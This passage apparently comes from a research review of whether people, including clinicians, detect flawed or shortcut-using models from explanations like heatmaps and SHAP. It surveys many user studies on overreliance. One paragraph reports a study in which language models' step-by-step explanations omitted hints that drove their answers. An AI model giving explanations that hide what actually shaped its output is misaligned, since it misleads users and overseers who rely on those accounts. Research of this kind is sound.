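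The 2020 paper is more informative about people with technical training. Its 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed models. In the flawed model's training images, each breed always had the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle. Most participants said that the heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with the three heatmap methods, and some participants still recommended the model. Many of them read the heatmaps correctly but did not reach a firm verdict.

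They had less trouble with a model trained on scrambled labels, which they rated at 1, 2 and 1. Most of them said they based their ratings on the model's wrong predictions, not on the heatmaps. Anyone who knows dogs can reject a model that calls a pug a beagle. But a model that relies on backgrounds will name the breeds correctly as long as the backgrounds match those in its training data, so knowing dogs is not enough to detect the flaw.

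### Where a suspicion comes from

If explanations mostly confirm what a reader already suspects, a qualified reader needs to be good at guessing what flaws a network might have. Several kinds of knowledge can help with this.

Knowledge of the field leads a radiologist to ask whether a network detects a collapsed lung or the drain that treats it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists similar cases, including the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin and the letters that show which side of the body an X-ray depicts. But it also notes that networks can predict a patient's race from several types of medical image in which human experts see no sign of it. In earlier work, the same researchers found that networks for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans used sex and race as shortcuts. They had to think of sex and race first, because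 their method was to compare the networks' heatmaps for the disease with heatmaps for sex and race.

Knowing how the data were collected can reveal signals of this kind. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 recorded features of patients, scanners and scanning protocols in a collection of breast MRI scans. The two strongest candidates for a shortcut were the scanner's magnet strength and the image's orientation. Magnet strength affects the whole image, so a heatmap has no particular spot to highlight. A reader is more likely to find it in the scanner records, and the person who knows those records may be a technician or a data manager rather than a doctor.

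Machine-learning specialists bring a third kind of knowledge, which is how networks have failed before. Adebayo and colleagues cite networks that relied on backgrounds, texture or skin tone, or on the type of scanner when looking for hip fractures. Someone who knows these cases can test a new model for the same failures without knowing much about hip fractures.

Knowing in general what can go wrong may not be enough to find a specific flaw. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 members of the public a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam for lawyers. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Most people know that an algorithm may discriminate by race or gender, but nobody fully worked out the rule. Of the 28 people who saw only eight candidates and the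 model's decisions, 12 noticed a possible problem with race or gender. Fewer did in the groups that also received accuracy figures or other background material. The researchers deliberately left out any ranking of the inputs, which would have exposed the rule, so the result shows how hard it is to find a flaw when the explanation lacks the relevant evidence.

### Cases in which an explanation did reveal a shortcut

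In the best-known success, explanations exposed a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, the researchers planted this flaw themselves by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed graduate students ten predictions, including a husky on snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. The students' trust in the model dropped substantially after they saw the explanations.

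This task was easier than the engineer's because the two mistakes were already a clue, and no one needs training to know that snow is not part of a wolf. But the researchers thought readers needed to understand spurious correlations, so they recruited only students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the wolf and husky test with 242 people. Participants studied five examples at a time, then predicted the classifier's answers on seven new images. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people did better with every heatmap method than with a control image unrelated to the model. This is good evidence that readers can infer from a few heatmaps that a model relies on a visible cue. But deciding whether to reject a model is a different task, and many people in the 2020 study stopped short of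 that decision.

The most serious counterexample is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The researchers examined an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, that recognised horses very well on a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. Its heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". Nobody had planted this flaw, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the organisers and participants of a competition that used these photographs had missed it for years.

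So explanations can expose a flaw that nobody suspected, but the conditions here were favourable. The tag was visible and common enough to turn up in a small sample of horse pictures, and everyone knows what a horse looks like. The researchers were experts in this kind of heatmap, and they had a sound model to compare against, which most auditors lack. It was a neural network trained on the same photographs, and its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider.

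Even these experts missed a shortcut in the neural network. They had filled in the borders of its input images to make them square, and the network learned to use the filling in aeroplane images, which was mostly plain blue. The researchers looked through heatmaps for all 20 types of object without noticing this. They found it only after software grouped similar heatmaps and showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several very different ways. Few papers report such a miss. Published discoveries show that a method can work, but we can't calculate a hit rate from them without a count of the flaws that readers overlooked.

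### Software that proposes suspects

Sorting heatmaps into groups can shorten the search when the reader has no hypothesis. The reader then has to explain a handful of groups instead of thousands of images. Other methods produce a list of candidate flaws.

In an early attempt, Adebayo and colleagues tried a method called ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

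SAEs may be better suited to finding flaws that nobody has described. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have underrated SAEs by testing them on the wrong tasks. One comparison covered 113 tasks in which the user already knew the concept, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier built on SAE features did no better than one built on the network's original activations. When the aim was to find out which concepts matter, for example in predicting which headlines people click on, SAEs produced more useful hypotheses than the alternatives. Errors also do less harm in a search than in a detector, because the user can check each candidate afterwards. Most of the evidence so far comes from text, and the paper proposes searching for spurious features in medical models as a future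 use.

The experiment by Fel and colleagues comes close to testing that proposal. They had Claude Opus 5.5 score the SAE features of chest X-rays for how spurious they were. For comparison, they also asked it the narrower question of whether a feature marked a tube, drain or similar line. With the broader question, the model found the drains as well as other cues, such as heart monitor electrodes. Classifiers corrected with either set of features performed about equally well.

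That result is more encouraging than anything from the 200 human readers, but the two experiments differ in important ways. The broader instructions told the model to look for medical equipment, which is a strong hint. The model also judged only the 120 features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from the rest, and nobody asked it whether a classifier without a flaw was flawed.

Candidates from any of these methods still need testing. *UNMASK* (2026) tests them for text classifiers using examples in which a cue points to the wrong label. Suppose exclamation marks usually go with positive reviews. The software takes the negative reviews that contain exclamation marks and counts how often the classifier labels them positive. If this happens significantly more often than for reviews without exclamation marks, the cue goes on to a further test with specially written variants.

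Asking a language model for its own reasons runs into the same difficulty as the human study. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put hints to the answer into questions for 11 models, in more than 9,000 test cases. The models' step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the hints, though the models confirmed noticing them when Mehta asked directly. Instructing the models to report any hint worked, but it also produced reports of hints that did not exist. An auditor who knows what to ask can get an answer this way, while a general request for anything suspicious brings false alarms. (Experiments with behaviours planted in language models test the same skill on harder cases.)

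The check in *UNMASK* needs real examples in which the cue and the label disagree. The altered hand X-rays include none, because the tag is on the X-ray of every child before puberty and on no others. An auditor would have to create such examples by pasting the tag onto other children's X-rays, and would do that only after thinking of the tag as a possible cue.

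## How well domain experts catch a wrong model from its explanation

A doctor should be able to notice when a heatmap highlights something unrelated to the disease, and reject the prediction. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), from the US patient-safety digest AHRQ PSNet, reports that each clinician saw a model's predictions for six patients, three of which came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite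 explanations*, describe one model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays. With the biased models, these highlighted irrelevant details, such as the low bone density of patients over 80.

Without help, the clinicians diagnosed about 73% of cases correctly. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

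These clinicians knew enough to judge the heatmaps, since any clinician knows that pneumonia affects the lungs and not the bones. But they first had to work out what the model was relying on. Jabbour thinks this was the obstacle, because "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". On a chest X-ray the ribs lie across the lungs, so a bright patch over thin bone can easily pass for a patch over lung tissue. A bias by age is also a pattern across patients, so it is hard to notice from only three. The accuracy figures don't show how many clinicians suspected a problem and followed the model anyway.

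### More confidence, little more accuracy

Other experiments have separated the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction that comes with it. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe one in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours from 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse, which helps explain why that gain was so small.

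A heatmap may be a poor explanation for a doctor. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, point out that it shows where a network responded but not what it found there. If the bright area contains both a suspicious pattern and a surgeon's ink mark, the doctor can't tell which led to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore trained a network to look for signs that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two such signs, and it names each one and outlines it on the image.

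In a three-stage experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin images first without help, then with the network's predictions, and finally with the explanations as well. The table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles.

| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with all predictions | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
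| Agreement with wrong predictions | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. The gain in accuracy could be chance, and so could the increase in agreement with wrong predictions. Naming the signs in the doctors' own vocabulary therefore made the system more welcome without making its mistakes noticeably easier to catch. (Trust was slightly higher when the network's reasons overlapped with the clinician's own, but the correlation was only 0.087.)

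In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested whether doctors pay more attention to an explanation when the advice looks dangerous. They put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin for a patient. The doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw recommended doses on a screen, together with four kinds of explanation, and could change their prescriptions. Some of the recommendations were unsafe. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked.

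The doctors looked at the screen an average of 962 times in the unsafe scenarios and 704 times in the safe ones. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to establish whether this difference was real. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

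For the blood-pressure drug, the doctors' final doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with only 0.04 for the safe ones. There was no such gap for fluid. The size of the difference depends partly on how extreme the unsafe doses were, but the doctors probably recognised a bad dose from their own knowledge of the drug, without much help from the explanations.

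One study of clinical geneticists hints at a more useful response to explanations. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with AI. When the AI's prediction was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. When it was right, their confidence rose by an average of 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. This is the effect an explanation should have, but the standard errors were large, and wrong predictions still led some geneticists to abandon a correct answer.

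### Experiments in which explanations helped

The best evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from two randomized experiments with people doing their usual work. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, recruited 48 workers at a Siemens factory to inspect circuit boards and 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a score below 90 indicated a suspected defect or lesion. Roughly half of each group also saw a heatmap.

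| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both gains in balanced accuracy were statistically significant, and the heatmaps did not slow anyone down. The factory workers improved in every respect, finding more defects and overruling more of the model's mistakes.

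The radiologists, by contrast, improved only on healthy X-rays, and found no more lesions with the heatmaps than without. Judging by the accuracy figures, they reported a lesion on about 32% of healthy X-rays with the score alone and about 23% with the heatmap. They had been too suspicious, and the heatmaps led them to agree more often with a model that was usually right. They also overruled the model less often when it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues do not say whether this drop was significant, but their general conclusion that heatmaps help experts overrule wrong predictions holds only for the factory.

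The model's own scores imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Many people judged each of these images, but five images in each set can show only a few of the ways a model can fail.

Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, trained models on data from lung-cancer patients who had received immunotherapy, which has lasting benefits for only some patients. Both lung specialists and other physicians predicted patients' outcomes better with a tool that used clinical and blood data and explained its predictions with SHAP. The experiment only compared physicians with and without the tool, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions rather than the explanations.

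The same model had an AUC of 0.74 for two-year survival on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but 0.60 on patients from Chicago. For predicting whether treatment would control the disease, its AUC in Chicago was 0.55, close to guessing. A physician in Chicago would need to notice that the model was much less reliable there, and an improvement in average predictions does not show that a SHAP plot would reveal this.

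### Beginners and experts in the same field

If catching a wrong prediction takes knowledge of the field, people with more of it should do better. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, gives a baseline for experts who have no explanation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against contrary evidence. The study examined how radiologists with different amounts of experience respond to wrong suggestions when rating mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which expresses how suspicious a finding is. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them up, and 12 of the 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

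| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did much better than less experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but almost the same when it was right. Even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the study did not compare these ratings with unaided ones, so some of these mammograms may have been hard to rate even without a suggestion.

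A similar experiment that did include explanations found no such protection. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. After a correct suggestion, the radiologists were right 78% of the time, and after an incorrect one they were wrong 72% of the time. Their error did not differ significantly with experience. Neither did it differ between those who saw heatmaps, those who also saw numerical attributes of the case, and those who saw neither. The radiologists had not ignored the heatmaps. They consulted them often, in many cases before looking at the suggestion itself. (The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result concerns how people use heatmaps and not how well software produces them.)

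Experts can also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 4 experts and 18 less experienced endoscopists to judge videos of the oesophagus with and without a system that marks suspected early cancer. When participants had judged a video correctly without help but the system was wrong, the non-experts switched to the wrong answer in 15 of 52 cases (29%) and the experts in 5 of 18 (28%). When participants had been wrong without help but the system was right, the non-experts corrected themselves in 70 of 183 cases (38%), but the experts did so in only 16 of 57 (28%).

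So these experts were no less likely than the others to be misled by wrong advice, and they benefited less from right advice. They were also more confident than the others, whether or not they were right. When asked why they had disregarded the system, endoscopists often said only that it "did not feel right". The comparison included only four experts, so it is weak evidence.

The most direct comparison of trained and untrained readers comes from education. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise refers to the student's effort, so a bare "good job" does not count. The language model GPT-4 gave an answer, which was wrong in 4 of every 20 cases. Depending on the condition, it also highlighted the passages that met the standard, explained its reasons in writing, or did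 both. The table shows how often people were wrong. For people who had AI help, the first two columns of figures measure over-reliance and the last two measure under-reliance.

| Help | Tutors, AI wrong | Laypeople, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Laypeople, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI's answer | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Answer and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
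| Answer and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Answer, highlighting and reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

The first row shows why raw figures for overreliance need a baseline. Both groups got more than half of these hard items wrong without any AI, so only the increase in errors above that level is due to the AI. The increase was larger for the laypeople, who followed both right and wrong advice more than the tutors did. Written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, while highlighting alone had no significant effect. The tutors lost most of their greater caution when they saw written reasons without highlighting, and their overreliance no longer differed significantly from the laypeople's.

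The tutors in the study by Chen, Li and colleagues trusted the AI less than the laypeople did, but nothing in the results suggests that they knew more about the task. Without AI, they were no more accurate than the laypeople (69.6% against 71.4%). They were 22 years old on average, and everyone in the study had just completed a short course on effective praise. The researchers nonetheless describe the tutors as experts who under-rely on AI and the laypeople as novices who over-rely on it.

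In two medical studies, experience had opposite effects on how much people gained from explanations. Among the dermatologists, those who regularly took part in scientific discussions of skin imaging gained the most, and accuracy fell most among those who rarely examined skin this way. The correlation was weak, at 0.2. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that an explained recommendation made junior clinicians more accurate in setting insulin doses but barely changed the accuracy of senior ones. Both groups became more confident. Perhaps the senior clinicians had less room to improve, while only experienced dermatologists could use the signs named in the explanations.

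The insulin system also shows that tailoring explanations to please experts can make them less useful for catching errors. Its designers started with an extension of SHAP that measures how inputs work together. Three specialists then reviewed the explanations, and the engineers added constraints based on medical knowledge until the specialists agreed that the explanations matched medical common sense. These constraints change the explanations but not the dosing model, so if the model relied on something medically absurd, they could hide this from clinicians.

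Other comparisons are too weak to settle the question. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), qualified radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not significant, and participants viewed the X-rays on their own devices. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a 2023 study by Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, senior radiologists especially valued the heatmap as a check on whether the model's answer was plausible. But the heatmap alone did not significantly improve accuracy, and only four radiologists took part.

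### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from how often the model was wrong. For yes-or-no questions, a simple formula gives the reader's accuracy:

Accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *u*) + *e*(1 − *o*)

Here *e* is the share of the model's predictions that are wrong, *u* is the reader's under-reliance and *o* is their overreliance. An explanation that makes people agree with the model more often lowers *u* and raises *o*. If *e* is small, the benefit of lower *u* outweighs the harm of higher *o*.

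The lung-lesion experiment shows how this works. The model was wrong on 10% of the X-rays. Without heatmaps, the radiologists rejected 27.6% of its right predictions and accepted 42.3% of its wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.724 + 0.1 × 0.577, or 70.9%. With heatmaps the figure is 79.0%, a gain of 8 points. Suppose instead that the model had been wrong half the time and the radiologists had reacted in the same way. Their accuracy would then have been 65.1% without heatmaps and 66.5% with them. Almost the entire benefit would have disappeared, although the heatmaps and the readers were the same. (In practice, people might become more careful with such a poor model.)

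Averaged over the four conditions with AI, the laypeople were right 75.5% of the time and the tutors 71.6%. The laypeople scored higher because they followed the AI more often, and it was right so often that accepting every answer would have scored 80%. With each group's habits unchanged, the tutors would have scored higher only if the AI had been wrong more than about 42% of the time. When the model is good, total accuracy therefore mostly reflects how often people agree with it, and a cautious expert can score lower than a credulous beginner.

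The table compares how much an explanation improved accuracy over showing the prediction alone. The first three rows give balanced accuracy, and the last two give ordinary accuracy.

| Readers | Wrong predictions | Points gained from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 2.5% | 7.7 |
| Radiologists, lung lesions | 10% | 4.7 |
| Dermatologists | About 19% | 0.9 (not significant) |
| Tutors | 20% | 0.4 to 2.6 (not significant) |
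| Michigan clinicians | Half of predictions from biased models | 1.5 with sound models, 2.3 with biased ones (latter not significant) |

The gains are largest where the model was most reliable, as the formula predicts. But five comparisons from such different tasks are weak evidence for a trend, and the formula can't explain why the factory workers became better at overruling the model's mistakes while the radiologists did not.

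A likely reason is that the workers could check the heatmap against the picture. Their heatmaps highlighted places where a circuit board differed from a faultless one, and a worker who looked there could see whether a component was missing. This took little experience. Laypeople recruited online gained almost as much from the heatmaps as the factory workers did (6.3 points of balanced accuracy, compared with 7.7). A lung lesion is much fainter and can resemble other things. In the Michigan experiment, doctors could not settle the diagnosis by looking at the highlighted area, because they also need the patient's history and laboratory results to tell pneumonia from heart failure.

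A heatmap also offers little to check when the model has missed something, because it may not highlight the spot. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study of such misses. When the AI wrongly marked a mammogram as clear, the share of cancers a typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time looking at the cancer.

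Small studies of prostate cancer on MRI scans support the idea that checking matters. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly and complained that they highlighted the wrong places. In another, seven radiologists scored the scans more accurately when they used interactive explanations based on medical concepts. Ud Din and colleagues conclude from this and similar evidence that explanations based on medical concepts or example cases are more promising than heatmaps. The type of explanation may well account for the difference, but different people judged different systems, and the dermatologists gained little from named signs.

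### The quality of the evidence

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk, partly because they counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk.

Most results are favourable, but they provide little evidence that clinicians can catch a wrong model. Of the studies that measured each outcome explicitly, 25 of 33 found that explanations helped clinicians understand the model, 24 of 33 found that they increased trust, and 23 of 34 found that they improved decisions. More trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it, and clinicians may overestimate how much they understand. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an AI system's output better than they did.

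The count for decisions is also too high. It includes the neurosurgeons, although nearly all of their improvement came from the prediction rather than the heatmap. The study that the reviewers call the most rigorous tested 118 people without medical expertise, so it is not evidence about doctors. They found that images altered to show what would have changed the model's answer were more satisfying and easier to understand than heatmaps.

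Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two that found a benefit used explanations designed to make doctors compare alternatives instead of reading a single justification. In one of the studies that found harm, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In the other, ten clinicians agreed with the system 86% of the time whichever type of explanation they saw.

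These studies are very few, but they deserve more weight than the dozens that asked clinicians whether they liked or understood the explanations. The Michigan experiment also deserves more weight because it was large, randomized who saw the heatmaps, and included models known to be biased. Senoner and colleagues' experiments are equally strong as tests of whether heatmaps improve people's work with a good model.

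Evidence from everyday practice is even rarer. Four of the 51 studies in the review took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and two of those had opposite results. In one, doctors at three hospitals graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately with live explanations. In the other, 45 emergency department physicians received predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19 and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learn when to distrust a model.

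## Why explanations persuade people and what makes them check

Explanations made many of these clinicians more confident but rarely helped them catch a wrong prediction. Most experiments on why this happens have used crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Researchers can recruit them by the hundred and change one thing at a time, such as how hard an explanation is to check. But crowd workers have little at stake and usually no special knowledge of the task, so the results may not apply to professionals.

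### Arguments for right and wrong answers

An explanation can give its reader a reason to agree with a prediction even when the prediction is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Earlier studies had used models that were much more accurate than people, so participants could improve just by agreeing with the model more often. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT.

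Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT. The arguments for right LSAT answers came from a test-preparation book. The book didn't argue for wrong answers, so one of the researchers wrote those arguments in the same style.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence they reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding highlights that supported the AI's answer gave 88%. On all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

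The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights did 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes in this set were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. The researchers suspect that seeing such obvious failures made people wary of the AI.

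Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 people's descriptions of how they had used the AI. Of these, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 had used them to read faster.

### When more information hides an error

Explanations can also distract people from the case they are judging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version used only these two inputs, and another used six more. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

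In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model with its formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for this unusual combination and added $350,000 each for the second and third bathrooms. People who saw the formula had this figure on their screens, but they corrected the predicted price less than people who did not see it. Another apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price. People without any model estimated this price best, people who saw only predictions did worse, and people who saw the formula did worst.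 A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had almost the same results.

The researchers considered two possible causes. All the numbers on the screen may have kept people from noticing the odd combination of rooms, or people may have anchored, meaning they stayed close to a number they already had in mind. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own, and those who could see the formula guessed the model's excessive price more accurately, so they may have anchored on it more. In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still corrected the errors less. When a red message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference was no longer significant. This favours the first explanation, although anchoring may have contributed in the earlier experiments.

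The researchers could see from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, so they knew which apartments it would get wrong. The participants were busy pricing apartments, and nobody had told them to look for flaws in the model. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model is in a position more like the researchers', if they have time to study it.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, though not always consciously, and so overreliance is not inevitable. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so the explanation gave people no new incentive to check.

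They tested this account on 731 crowd workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments. For some groups, it also showed its path. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the mistake.

| What participants had | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted path, easy or medium maze | No clear change from the suggestion alone |
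| Highlighted path, hard maze | Lower than with the suggestion alone |
| Path described in words, any maze | No clear change from the suggestion alone |
| Path that turned blue after crossing a wall, hard maze | Fell to zero |
| Bonus of 50 cents for a right answer instead of 1 cent, hard maze | Lower |

The highlighted path helped on hard mazes because it saved people a long search. The description in words ("left, left, up, right") contained the same information, but readers had to map each step onto the maze. Only 15 people saw the blue path, so the figure of zero is imprecise, but it suggests that people rarely follow advice they can easily see is wrong.

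Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the trade-off in words. In symbols, a simple version says that checking is worthwhile if

*e* × *d* × *B* > *c*

Here *e* is the chance that the prediction is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal and correct the error, *B* is the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and *c* is the cost of the check in time and effort. (This assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a right prediction.)

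If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a check always works, the check is worth 0.2 × 1 × 50, or 10 cents, when the bonus is 50 cents, and 0.2 cents when the bonus is 1 cent. The standard pay in these experiments was $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. At that rate, the larger bonus justifies 30 seconds of checking and the smaller one about half a second. Suppose that solving a hard maze takes two minutes and tracing a highlighted path takes 15 seconds (both times are invented). It then makes sense to trace the path but not solve the maze for 50 cents, and to do neither for 1 cent.

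Money is only part of the benefit. In the first experiment, right answers earned no bonus, but highlighted paths still reduced overreliance on hard mazes. Some participants enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to be right. In another experiment, the researchers measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. People gave up more for a highlighted path than for one described in words, and more on medium mazes than on easy ones, as the account predicts.

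The inequality also implies that a 50-cent bonus justifies just 1.5 seconds of checking if the AI is wrong only 1% of the time. People will therefore tend to check a reliable model less, and its rare errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

For a doctor, *B* is far larger than 50 cents, so the account predicts more checking. It also suggests why high stakes did not protect the clinicians in the Michigan experiment. If a heatmap gives a doctor little chance of recognising the error, *d* is close to zero and even a careful check helps little. The clinicians may also have thought the model was wrong less often than it was. We can't tell from the maze experiments which of these mattered more.

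### Explanations that a reader can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reviewed the mixed results of such experiments and proposed that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the prediction. Describing how the AI reached its answer is not enough. A highlighted path through a maze meets this standard because the AI's chosen exit must be right if the path never crosses a wall. A SHAP plot does not, because the reader can't confirm from a list of contributions to a credit score that the applicant will repay the loan.

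The theory fits the success of the Siemens factory workers, who could check a heatmap against the circuit board. It also fits the lack of improvement on the LSAT questions, where judging an argument is about as hard as answering the question.

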